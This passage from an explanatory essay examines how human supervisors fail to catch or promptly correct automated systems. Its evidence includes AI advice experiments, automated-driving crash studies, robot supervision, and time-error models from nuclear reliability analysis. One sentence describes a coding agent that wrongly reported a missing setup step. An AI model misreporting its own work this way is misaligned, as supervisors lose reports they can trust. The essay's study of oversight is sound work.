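Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, people who judged before seeing the AI's suggestion were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. Every suggestion in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake agreed with the AI. Some of those mistakes would have happened without the AI. But the unaided answers of the people who judged first did not become significantly less accurate over the session, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the same people's final answers.

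These participants had heard the sound and reached an answer, and those whose answer was correct often abandoned it. This discounting seems to have been much more common here than in the life-support simulation, perhaps because people find it easier to doubt their own hearing than a flow meter.

The participants also lost confidence in their unaided answers, even though these were no less accurate. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led physicians to question their own judgement instead of the AI's. They can't say exactly what caused the results in the last block, because in that block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

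### Is the machine to blame?

People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found little difference between AI and human advice in a military task. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study measured only commission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

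Neither cadets nor the public changed their answers at a statistically different rate with AI advice than with human advice. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, and the public did so in 12.1% and 11.1%. Cadets switched more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of rounds) than when testing was still under way (4.6%), while the public switched about equally often in both cases.

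The cadets were also less likely to follow wrong advice from the AI. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, based on a statistical model. The paper's raw rates are lower, 3.9% and 9.0%, because they also include rounds where the AI was right.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, although they can't establish this. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

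People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some received a language model's suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

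### A reasonable bet or an error?

Following advice that turns out to be wrong isn't always a mistake. If the advice is usually right and the supervisor can't check it, following it may be the best policy available. Kahn and colleagues therefore measured commission errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it themselves.

Even when supervisors can check advice, doing so may not be worthwhile, as in the tank example. In the life-support simulation, the aid had been right 18 times in a row. Suppose the chance of a wrong diagnosis was then one in 20. A wrong repair would add about a minute of manual control, so skipping the check would add an average of 3 seconds. Opening and reading two to four values would probably take longer, so skipping the check would make sense if only the participant's time mattered.

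The participants seem to have been influenced somewhat by the effort involved, as they completed 98% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91% for the hardest. But the researchers had told them to check, and a crew whose oxygen was running low would consider a wrong repair worse than losing one minute of somebody's time.

This defence also does not apply to the 11 people in the first experiment who opened every necessary reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. They had already made the effort that someone making a sensible bet would have saved.

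A supervisor who checks automated advice and finds that another source contradicts it has to decide which is more likely to be right. In Skitka's flight experiment, students knew they could trust the gauges, so obeying an instruction that the gauges contradicted was plainly an error. The decision is harder when the other source is the supervisor's own judgement.

For example, suppose a physician in the heart-sound trial classified 80% of recordings correctly without help, and the physician's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. The table shows how often the two would disagree, and how often the AI would be right when they did.

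| AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in 10 recordings | Chance that the AI is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (the stated figure) | 2.2 | 86% |
| 90% (first block) | 2.6 | 69% |
| 60% (second block) | 4.4 | 27% |
| 50% (third block) | 5.0 | 20% |
| 0% (last block) | 8.0 | 0% |

A physician who believed the stated figure would have been right to defer to the AI at first, though not by the second block. The researchers did not announce the change, so it would be harsh to blame anyone for accepting the first few wrong answers. But disagreements would have become steadily more frequent, from about two or three in the first ten recordings to eight in the last ten.

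When a physician and the AI disagree more often, either could have got worse, but the AI was the more likely cause here because a physician's hearing and training are unlikely to deteriorate sharply within 40 recordings. The participants who judged first were best placed to notice, because they could compare their own answer with the AI's every time. Even when the researchers asked, only a third of them reported that the AI had become less reliable.

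## Why do supervisors intervene late?

A supervisor can catch the controller's failure and still close the valve too late. After the first cue appears, the supervisor has to notice it, understand that it calls for action, choose an action and carry it out. Any of these stages can take too long, as the tank's two late supervisors showed.

Researchers can tell the stages apart only if they record more than the final action. Some of the most detailed records come from driving experiments, where cameras capture the driver's eyes and hands in the last seconds before a crash.

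### Crashing with eyes on the object

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of these, 76 drivers supervised a highly automated car for 30 minutes, until the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane and exposed a stationary object. Twenty-one drivers crashed into the object while looking at it.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video of the same 76 drivers to time each step of their response. The drivers sat in a Volvo that followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h, with a safety driver in the back seat. The researchers had told them to supervise continuously and explained that the system had limits, giving objects in the lane as one example of when to intervene. Drivers who looked away too long or too often got a reminder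 to watch the road.

The object was a garbage bag for 46 drivers and a car-shaped balloon for the other 30. It came into view when it was about 11 seconds away, as the Volvo came over a crest. The lead car hid it from 8 seconds away until about 3 seconds away, when the lead car swerved. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

The researchers noted when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel, started to steer and pressed the brake. The 21 drivers who crashed were generally later to look surprised, take the wheel and steer than the 55 who avoided the object. All 55 had taken the wheel and started to steer with at least a second to spare, and six of them also braked. Of the 21 who crashed, only about 14 had their hands on the wheel by impact, only about 11 had started to steer, and none braked. About ten of the crashes were therefore omission errors, and the rest were late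 interventions that failed.

After the event, the drivers rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle it. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed. None of the 26 with low trust or the four in between did. The table shows how many seconds before reaching the object the median driver in each group reacted.

| Group | First sign of surprise | Start of steering |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | 7.57 | 1.10 |
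| Low trust | 7.34 | 1.91 |
| Required to keep hands on the wheel | 7.46 | 1.31 |
| Not required to | 7.62 | 1.58 |
| Balloon car in the road | 8.54 | Similar to the bag |
| Garbage bag in the road | 6.54 | Similar to the balloon car |

High-trust and low-trust drivers noticed the object at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers started steering 0.8 seconds later. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 16 metres in that time.

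Noticing an object sooner did not make drivers steer sooner. Drivers were surprised by the balloon car two seconds earlier than by the bag, but they started steering at similar times and crashed at almost the same rate (8 of 30 for the balloon car and 13 of 46 for the bag). Drivers who were required to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often (9 of 30) as those who were not (12 of 46). Much of the delay must therefore have come after drivers noticed the object, and for reasons other than the time it takes to grasp the wheel.

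Late noticing may still help explain why only some of the high-trust drivers crashed. Those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who did not, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Why looking was not enough

A driver who sees a bag in the road knows where the bag is, but not whether the car will avoid it. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards they had expected the automation to act, and 77% said they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised it too late.

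Someone who expects the car to brake discovers that it won't only when it passes the point where a working system would have braked. On the test track, the object was in clear view for about three seconds, so by then the person had little time left to react.

Pipkorn and colleagues offer a similar explanation based on looming, the growth of an object's image in the eye as it gets closer. They propose that drivers act when the image grows more than they predicted, and that drivers who expect the car to brake let the image grow more before they act. They cite an experiment on adaptive cruise control, which slows a car when the vehicle ahead slows. When this function failed without warning, its users braked later than people with ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the car to brake.

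The cruise-control comparison is useful because the trust ratings from the Volvo experiments are weak evidence that trust causes late intervention. Drivers gave the ratings after the event, and a driver who has just hit a bag may conclude that they must have trusted the car.

Clear instructions don't remove the delay. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people drove through a simulated town, sometimes by hand and sometimes supervising a car that steered and controlled its own speed. The researchers told them that the automation could not detect or respond to any hazard. When a pedestrian stepped into the road or an oncoming car turned across their path, drivers first looked at the hazard about equally early in both modes, but they first steered or braked 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later when they were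 supervising.

Drivers may react sooner if they can see what the automation has missed. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) exposed 48 drivers to six silent failures each in a simulator. The hazard, or a sign of it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. Drivers took over in about 85% of cases, but with an average of only 1.1 seconds left before the collision.

Some of these drivers had a windscreen display that drew a box around every object the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. Drivers with this display reported better situation awareness than drivers without it, and drivers who reported better awareness took over earlier. The display had no significant effect on when drivers took over beyond its link with awareness. However, drivers rated their awareness after each event, so knowing whether they had taken over in time may have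 influenced their ratings.

### Getting back into the task

The drivers on the Volvo track received reminders whenever they stopped watching the road, which probably prevented some late noticing. *Were they in the loop during automated driving?* (Louw, Madigan and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulator experiment designed instead to reduce drivers' engagement. The 75 drivers were divided into five groups. Some could not see the road through simulated fog, some had a quiz or a memory task, and one group had no distraction. Then the view cleared and a flashing symbol indicated that the automation was uncertain. In two of the six events, the vehicle ahead braked hard about three seconds later, which left drivers another three seconds to avoid a crash.

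Nineteen drivers crashed in the first of these critical events. In the first two seconds after the symbol appeared, only 51% of their fixations were on the centre of the road. For the drivers who avoided a crash, the figure was about 71% in the first second and 84% in the next. In the third second, the drivers who crashed fixated more on the centre of the road than the others did (97% against 71%).

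The drivers who crashed were therefore looking straight ahead by the time the other vehicle braked, but they had started looking there later than the other drivers. Louw and colleagues suggest that surprise may have overloaded these drivers, or that they may have trusted the car to deal with the hazard. The eye movements fit either explanation. Only four drivers crashed in the second critical event. By then, the participants had learned that the car might not brake for them, but they also had more practice at taking over.

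Warning signs can appear long before an emergency. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70% of the drivers who crashed on the Volvo track had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half-hour. Drivers who responded slowly to attention reminders or stared fixedly at the centre of the road were also more likely to crash. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues developed an algorithm that a car with an eye tracker could use to detect insufficiently engaged drivers and respond, for example by switching off the automation.

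Passive monitoring can also make people slower to decide what to do. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people who did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the system failed. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that a shift from active to passive processing of information most likely caused this loss.

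The tank shows how this might happen. Someone who had opened the inlet by hand and was timing the fill would know roughly how full the tank should be after a minute, and would see at once that a display stuck at 200 litres was wrong. A person who had only watched the controller would first have to work out the expected level while the water was rising.

### What changes when the system asks for help

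If a system asks its supervisor to take over, the supervisor no longer has to discover the problem or wonder who should deal with it. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) compared the Volvo experiments with another test-track experiment, in which the car asked drivers to take over shortly before a hazard came into view. Every driver took over, nobody crashed, and the drivers responded much as they did after driving by hand.

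This suggests that drivers can act in time when they know it's their job. But the request wasn't the only difference between the experiments. In the second, the automation did not need supervision and the request came before the hazard was visible, whereas drivers in the first had about three seconds to act after the object reappeared.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeover requests and defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. Across 520 cases from earlier studies, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Across 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. A few drivers usually take much longer than the rest, so a car that allowed only the average would give many people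 too little time.

Most of the variation in response time seems to come from thinking rather than moving. The review cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet into position changed little between situations. Traffic had more effect on the time to the first conscious action. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to act in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, where they had more vehicles to consider before choosing a manoeuvre. Talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level.

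The first action also comes well before the driver has finished dealing with the hazard. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover time from the total time that various studies recommended giving drivers. On average, this left 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The NRC's method for reactors also allows for a gap between the first action and the end of the response.

### Waiting on purpose

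Most of the delays described so far seem unintended. But a supervisor may also notice a possible problem, know that it might need action, and decide to wait because the automation may correct itself or a few more seconds may show that nothing is wrong. Waiting provides more information but leaves less time to act, so the supervisor should intervene when the expected harm from waiting another moment exceeds the expected value of what they would learn.

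Suppose that a short wait would show for certain whether a fault is real. Call the chance that it is real *p*, and call the extra chance of harm from waiting, if the fault is real, *h*. The supervisor should then act at once if:

*p* × *h* × cost of the harm > (1 − *p*) × cost of an unneeded intervention

The left side is the expected loss from waiting, and the right side is the expected gain, because a supervisor who waits may discover that the alarm is false and avoid intervening needlessly.

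For example, suppose the tank's supervisor sees that the gauge and the controller's display disagree. The supervisor can't tell at a glance which one is stuck, but can find out by watching them for 10 seconds, because 20 litres flow in and only the working instrument moves. If each is equally likely to be stuck, an overflow costs $1,000, and closing the inlet needlessly costs $50 because somebody has to restart the run, then watching is worth 0.5 × $50 = $25.

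The supervisor needs another 10 seconds to decide and close the valve. The inflow varies slightly, so if the gauge is right, the tank will overflow between 95 and 105 seconds after the fault began, with every moment in that range equally likely. The table shows how watching would affect the risk of overflow, with times in seconds after the fault began.

| Supervisor notices | Valve closed without watching | Valve closed after watching | Extra chance of overflow | Expected cost of watching | Better choice |
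|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | 65 | 0% | $0 | Watch first |
| 67 | 77 | 87 | 0% | $0 | Watch first |
| 76 | 86 | 96 | 10% | $50 | Close at once |
| 80 | 90 | 100 | 50% | $250 | Close at once |

The choice changes at about 75 seconds. After that, the supervisor should close the valve first and find out which instrument is stuck afterwards.

A supervisor who notices the problem at 67 seconds could close the valve at 77 seconds, within the 80-second target. If the supervisor watches first, they close it at 87 seconds, which is late, even though watching was the better choice given these costs. Whether to count such a success as a failure is a separate question.

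The "moment" in the rule has to be long enough for the supervisor to learn something. In one second, only 2 litres flow in, which may be too little to see on the gauge. A supervisor who considered only the next second would conclude that they would learn nothing by waiting, and would close the valve at once, even at 45 seconds.

Checking also has to stop once it has answered the question. The supervisor who noticed at 45 seconds and doubted the gauge for 37 seconds could have checked it in 10. The other 27 seconds revealed nothing more and would have left less time to respond if a valve had jammed.

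On the Volvo track, drivers had little reason to wait and see whether the car would brake. The track was almost empty, so touching the brakes unnecessarily would have done almost no harm, and even a small chance that the car would not react was a good reason to act. Most of the drivers who crashed said that they had not realised in time that they needed to act, not that they had decided to wait.

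Drivers in Lee and colleagues' simulator study had a reason to wait before intervening. The researchers had asked them to keep the automation on as much as possible, and some pedestrians walked towards the road but stopped at the kerb. Drivers were less likely to react to these pedestrians when supervising the automation than when driving by hand. Part of their delay may therefore have been a sensible way to avoid unnecessary interventions, though it left them less time when a pedestrian did step out.

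Researchers can test whether a delay is deliberate by changing how much time people have. In most of the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers took longer to act when they had more time, although two experiments found little change or a slight decrease. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, for example, drivers took over after an average of 2.10 seconds when they had 5 seconds and 2.89 seconds when they had 7. Drivers who were reacting as fast as they could would have taken equally long in both cases, so some probably used the extra time to look around first.

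The expected harm from waiting also depends on what has already gone wrong. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026), which considers human supervision of AI agents, found that records of an agent's earlier errors improved predictions of later ones. For example, one coding agent in the data failed to open a file because it used the wrong path, and later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. A supervisor who has just seen an agent make a mistake should therefore expect more mistakes, which increases the expected harm from waiting longer.

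Yan and colleagues built a mathematical model that weighs this risk against the burden of supervising and of switching control between human and AI. In simulations, switching control in response to recent errors did better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. But the model assumes that the supervisor sees each error as it happens. With silent failures, errors could build up before the supervisor had any reason to reconsider.

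### Were the experienced supervisors late?

If waiting is sometimes wise, people who know a system well might intervene later than beginners. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, found this pattern among 27 people who supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had moderate experience with AI and robotics, and five had substantial experience with these or with the simulator.

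The robot could get stuck or waste time in tunnels it had already explored. Participants could help once per tunnel by marking a point for it to drive to. Until then, everyone saw the same recording, so differences in timing came from the participants. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot covered after each intervention. Their reference time for intervening was 10 seconds after the robot got stuck at a planned failure point.

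Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, who tended to wait until the robot was close to the planned failure. The robot explored more ground after their interventions than after a novice's or with no help. The novices' help made no significant difference overall. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help.

Some participants said they had waited on purpose. One intermediate participant gave the stuck robot 10 to 20 seconds because "it sometimes figures out an issue after that amount of time." An experienced participant who had intervened thought afterwards that the robot might have recovered without help.

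These later interventions seem better judged than the novices' early ones, but the experiment does not show that waiting caused the better results. The experienced participants also chose better destinations and pointed the robot away from trouble, whereas novices and intermediates often sent it on detours. To separate timing from skill, the researchers could have simulated the experienced participants' instructions at the times novices intervened, and vice versa.

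The task also gave participants reasons to wait. A robot that sits in a tunnel for another 20 seconds loses only exploration time, whereas the drivers on the Volvo track had about three seconds to avoid a crash. Participants could also intervene only once per tunnel, so intervening early left them unable to help with a worse problem later. Most real supervisors can intervene again, so they have less reason to wait.

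The difference between the groups is also less certain than the reported significance levels imply. The experienced group had only five people, and the statistical test appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, even though each person made four.

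## Is a late intervention that succeeds a failure in its own right?

The late supervisor closed the tank's valve at 92 seconds, 12 seconds after the target time and about 8 seconds before the tank would have overflowed. This counts as a success if we record only whether the tank overflowed, but as a failure if we record only whether the supervisor met the target. Both measures are defensible, but each misses something the other captures, so there is a good case for recording late successes separately. Not every late success is somebody's fault, and some have no bad consequences.

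### Where existing schemes put lateness

Specialists in human reliability estimate how likely people are to perform the tasks an industrial plant requires. They have included time in their definitions since the 1960s, but they disagree about what kind of error a late action is.

*Understanding Human Performance and Error*, a guide for the chemical process industry, quotes a 1966 definition by David Meister, under which a person fails by not providing a required function "within a required time period". Meister's 1977 classification has no group for lateness. Its four groups are doing a required action incorrectly, not doing it, doing it out of sequence, and doing something that wasn't required. According to the guide, Alan Swain suggested another category for failing to act within an allotted time, which is particularly relevant when a person has to respond to a hazardous situation.

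Swain (1978), in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, listed "time error" as a fifth category of error, after omission, commission, extraneous actions and actions out of sequence. Swain was developing the handbook at Sandia Laboratories in the United States, for use in nuclear plants. But according to He, Andersson and colleagues (2018), in *Errors of Commission in HRA*, the handbook's now classic method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), treats acting too early or too late as a type of commission error, like selecting the wrong control or doing too much or too little.

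Counting a late action as a commission error makes sense if "commission" means doing a task incorrectly, which includes doing it at the wrong time. But it works badly for automated aids, because it groups the supervisor who closed the valve late with the one who opened the inlet in response to a false message. The first supervisor overcame the automation's mistake, while the second acted on it.

Analysts who build event trees classify lateness differently. An event tree is a diagram of how an accident might develop, with a new set of branches wherever equipment or people might succeed or fail. In *Human-centered modeling in human reliability analysis* (1997), Mosneron-Dupin, Reer and colleagues describe three branches for a required action: the correct action, no action and an unrequired action. They put delayed actions in the "no action" branch with omissions. According to He and colleagues,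 most current safety assessments consider only two outcomes, treating a required response as either carried out correctly or not carried out at all.

In 1993, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel classified errors by how behaviour visibly departs from a plan, whatever the mental cause. His scheme lists delayed start, delayed completion and omission separately (Bolton's 2017 paper, *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, sets it out in full). A supervisor who reaches for the valve at 92 seconds has made a delayed start. One who reaches for it at 70 seconds but struggles with a stiff handle until 92 has started on time and finished late. In research on automation, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review mentions extremely delayed reactions alongside omissions.

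The table applies these schemes to two late closings of the tank's valve.

| Scheme | Closed at 105 seconds, after the overflow | Closed at 92 seconds, before the overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Meister's 1966 definition | Failure | Failure only if the required period ends before 92 seconds |
| Swain's 1978 categories | Time error | Time error only if the allotted time ends before 92 seconds |
| THERP | Commission error | Commission error only if the action counts as too late |
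| Event tree | No action | Correct action |
| Hollnagel's scheme | Delayed start | Delayed start if the plan called for earlier action |

Closing the valve at 105 seconds is an error under every scheme, and the schemes differ only in what they call it. Under most of them, whether closing it at 92 seconds is also an error depends on whether the time allowed ends at the target or at the point of no return. An event tree can only count the closing at 92 seconds as a success. That is reasonable for an analyst who wants to know only whether the plant ends up safe, because closing the valve just before the point of no return leaves the plant safe, while closing it afterwards leaves the plant in much the same state as never closing it.

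Swain's slides offer a better test for anyone studying the supervisor. They define an action, or a lack of action, as an error if it reduces or could reduce a desired system function. By this definition, waiting until 92 seconds was an error because it could have made the tank overflow, even though it did not.

The choice of category also affects what analysts look for. When He and colleagues surveyed nuclear organisations, only four of the 17 that answered the question had explicitly modelled commission errors made after an accident begins, together with their effects on the plant. Analysts who class late actions as commission errors could easily leave them out, unless a separate calculation of response times includes them.

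### What the word "success" leaves out

The late supervisor took too long to begin, but then saw that the gauge and the display disagreed, worked out which was wrong and chose the right action. The supervisor who never looked at the gauge failed at the first step, detection. Someone who saw both cases filed as omissions might wrongly conclude that the late supervisor could not recognise a stuck sensor.

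Harm can also build up before a successful intervention. The controller should have shut the inlet at 320 litres, which the water reached 60 seconds after the sensor stuck. The tank held 340 litres when the timely supervisor closed the valve at 70 seconds, and 384 litres when the late supervisor closed it at 92 seconds. If each litre above 320 costs $2 to drain and treat, the timely intervention costs $40 and the late one $128. Neither tank overflowed, so a list of overflows would not show this difference.

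The late supervisor also had less time to deal with a further problem. Suppose the valve occasionally jams and takes 15 seconds to free. The timely supervisor would then close it at 85 seconds, still before the overflow, but the late supervisor would close it at 107 seconds, after the tank had overflowed. The late supervisor's success therefore depended on the valve not jamming.

A late success is still not as bad as an overflow, but it resembles a failure in some ways and a timely success in others. A record with only two categories can show only one set of resemblances.

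### The chance of running out of time

How dangerous a delay is depends on how long supervisors usually take, how long they have, and how much both times vary. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method, whose timeline appeared earlier, includes a way to calculate this. Xing and colleagues split the probability *P* that people fail at an action into two parts:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*c) × (1 − *P*t)

*P*c is the chance that people make a mistake in detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do or doing it, assuming they have enough time. *P*t is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available, assuming they work at a normal pace. They succeed only if they avoid both kinds of failure, so the formula multiplies the chances of avoiding each and subtracts the result from 1. Time pressure can make people more likely to err, and analysts include that effect in *P*c.

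NRC analysts already distinguish getting an action wrong from running out of time. They combine the two only when they enter the failure in the plant's risk model, generally as an omission.

To calculate *P*t, an analyst considers every length that the window might have. For each length, the analyst multiplies its probability by the chance that the response would take longer than that, and then adds up the results. In mathematical form:

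*P*t = ∫ [1 − *F*required(*t*)] × *f*available(*t*) d*t*, for *t* from 0 to infinity

Here *f*available(*t*) is the probability density of the time available, and *F*required(*t*) is the chance that the response takes no longer than *t*. If both times follow normal distributions (bell curves) and are independent, the formula becomes much simpler:

*P*t = 1 − Φ[(mean time available − mean time required) / √(SD of time available² + SD of time required²)]

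SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the number in brackets.

For the tank, it is convenient to measure both the time available and the time required from when the sensor sticks, rather than from when the supervisor receives the cue, as in the NRC's timeline. The earlier start adds the same delay to both times, so it doesn't change whether a response is fast enough. But the time required now includes the time until the supervisor notices the problem.

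Suppose supervisors take 60 seconds on average to close the valve, with an SD of 20 seconds. The tank takes 100 seconds on average to overflow, with an SD of 10 seconds because the inflow varies more than in the earlier examples. The averages differ by 40 seconds, and the combined SD is √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4 seconds. Since 40 / 22.4 = 1.79, *P*t is about 3.7%.

Now suppose every response takes 20 seconds longer. The averages then differ by only 20 seconds, which is 0.89 combined SDs, and *P*t rises to about 18.6%. If supervisors also have a 2% chance of making a mistake for other reasons, the total chance of failure rises from 5.6% to 20.2%.

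The table leaves out those other mistakes and separates the successes by whether the supervisor met the 80-second target.

| Result per 100 stuck sensors | Usual speed | 20 seconds slower |
|---|---|---|
| Valve closed by the target time, no overflow | 84.0 | 49.8 |
| Valve closed after the target time, no overflow | 12.3 | 31.6 |
| Overflow | 3.7 | 18.6 |

Overflows become five times as common, but the slower supervisors still prevent more than 80% of them. A plant manager who tracks only overflows might take a long time to notice that anything has changed. After five stuck sensors, the slower supervisors have a 36% chance of having had no overflows.

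Response times would probably reveal the change sooner. The slower supervisors have a 50% chance of missing the target at least three times out of five, compared with 3% for supervisors working at the usual speed. A single late response would prove little, because supervisors working at the usual speed also respond late at least once in most sets of five.

A late success on one task can also cause a failure on another. Xing and colleagues point out that crews who respond slowly to one problem have less time for the next. If a supervisor finishes with another tank 20 seconds late before turning to this one, the average time available falls from 100 to 80 seconds. The chance of an overflow is again 18.6%, because losing 20 seconds from the time available has the same effect as adding 20 seconds to the time required. If the second tank overflows, a record of outcomes alone would show a success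 at the first tank and a failure at the second, although the delay arose at the first.

### How far to trust the calculation

These percentages depend on the shapes of the distributions. A normal distribution is symmetrical, so it makes very slow responses look rarer than they are. It also allows for impossible negative times, but that hardly matters here because only about 0.1% of the curve for the usual response times lies below zero.

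NRC staff therefore recommend a lognormal distribution for the time required, which has a longer tail of slow responses. If the time required by the tank's supervisors followed a lognormal distribution with the same average and standard deviation as before, a 20-second delay would raise the chance of an overflow from about 5% to about 18%. The chance would be multiplied by about three and a half instead of five.

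The shape of the distribution matters more when failures are rare. In an example by Xing and colleagues, half of the crews finish an action within 20 minutes and 95% within 24 minutes. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95% chance of being no more than 35 minutes. The table shows how *P*t changes with the distribution assumed for the time available. The time required is assumed to be lognormal in every case.

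| Assumption about the time available | Chance of running out of time |
|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.29% |
| Gamma | 0.29% |
| Normal | 0.59% |
| Weibull | 2.5% |
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.013% |

The Weibull distribution gives a much higher result because it makes unusually short windows more likely. A fixed window gives a result more than 20 times lower than the lognormal one because it rules out short windows. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that single estimates can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and plant conditions.

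The simple formula also assumes that the two times are independent, which may be wrong for the tank. A fast inflow shortens the time available, but it also makes the gauge move away from the frozen display sooner. If supervisors therefore notice the problem sooner when they have less time, the real chance of an overflow will be lower than the formula gives. The chance of failure could be higher than the formula gives in a plant where a severe fault shortens the time available and also sets off a dozen confusing alarms.

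So the calculation is better for showing that a modest delay can greatly increase the risk than for predicting exactly how many tanks will overflow.

### Is lateness just a milder omission?

At 80 seconds, neither the late supervisor nor the one who never looked at the gauge had done anything about the stuck sensor. One could therefore argue that a late intervention is only an omission judged by a stricter deadline.

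This is partly right. If the tank held only 370 litres, it would overflow at 85 seconds. An observer who stopped watching then would record an omission, although the supervisor would have closed the valve 7 seconds later. The same problem affects the Volvo test-track crashes that looked like omissions, because some of those drivers may have been about to steer. When an accident ends the observation after a few seconds, an apparent omission may be a late intervention that was cut short.

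Omissions differ from very late interventions because extra time doesn't reliably prevent them. With the normal distributions used above, nearly all of the slower supervisors would close the valve within 160 seconds. But a supervisor who trusts the display and never looks at the gauge would let even a much larger tank overflow, because they wouldn't respond without some new cue.

A real group of supervisors may include both kinds of people. The NRC method allows analysts to describe the time required with five percentiles, instead of forcing it into a standard curve, if the personnel fall into two distinct groups. Experiments could show whether a group divides this way, but not if the experimenters record every missed target as an omission.

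The objection is therefore most convincing to someone who cares only about the plant's final state, or who has watched too briefly to tell the two errors apart. Someone who wants to know whether giving supervisors more time would help has the least reason to accept it.

### Who chooses the target time?

The tank's target time was 80 seconds because competent supervisors were expected to check the gauge at least every 45 seconds. Someone else might have chosen 40 or 60 seconds, which would have made the target 75 or 95 seconds, and the late supervisor would have met the 95-second target.

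The table shows how much this choice matters, using the same distributions of response times as before. The percentages include late responses that failed.

| Target time | Late responses at the usual speed | Late responses when 20 seconds slower |
|---|---|---|
| 75 seconds | 23% | 60% |
| 80 seconds | 16% | 50% |
| 95 seconds | 4% | 23% |

A report that 16% of responses were late therefore means little unless it explains the target. Someone who chose the target after seeing the data could make the same supervisors look excellent or careless. But the comparison between the columns still holds, because the slower supervisors are late more often under every target. Even a somewhat arbitrary target can be used to detect a change, as long as the target stays the same.

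Targets can be based on evidence. In its guidance, the NRC advises analysts to review operating and simulator records and to ask operators how long the fastest and slowest crews would take. Xing and colleagues also report an analysis of control-room actions in which the 95th percentile of the time required was about 1.6 times the median. At that ratio, if the median for competent crews were 30 minutes, 95% of them would meet a target of about 48 minutes. The ratio comes from nuclear control rooms, though, and according to the NRC document, times may vary more for actions elsewhere in a plant. There is no reason to expect the same ratio for drivers or people who supervise software.

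Some judgement remains, but this is also true of estimates that few people would call arbitrary. As part of an evaluation of the NRC method, *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a workshop on how to estimate the time required and the time available. Four NRC specialists and two from industry spent two and a half hours discussing good practice and pitfalls. The methods alone gave them enough to discuss without having to settle on any numbers. The point of no return depends on such estimates as much as the target time does.

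### The cost of acting early

If lateness counts against supervisors, they may start to act too soon. Both THERP and Hollnagel's scheme include actions that come too early, but analysts have paid less attention to them. Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues criticise an example in the THERP handbook for overlooking early action. After a large leak of reactor coolant, operators have two minutes from an alarm to switch the emergency cooling to a different mode. The analysis covers the chance that they don't switch in time, but not what would happen if they switched before the alarm.

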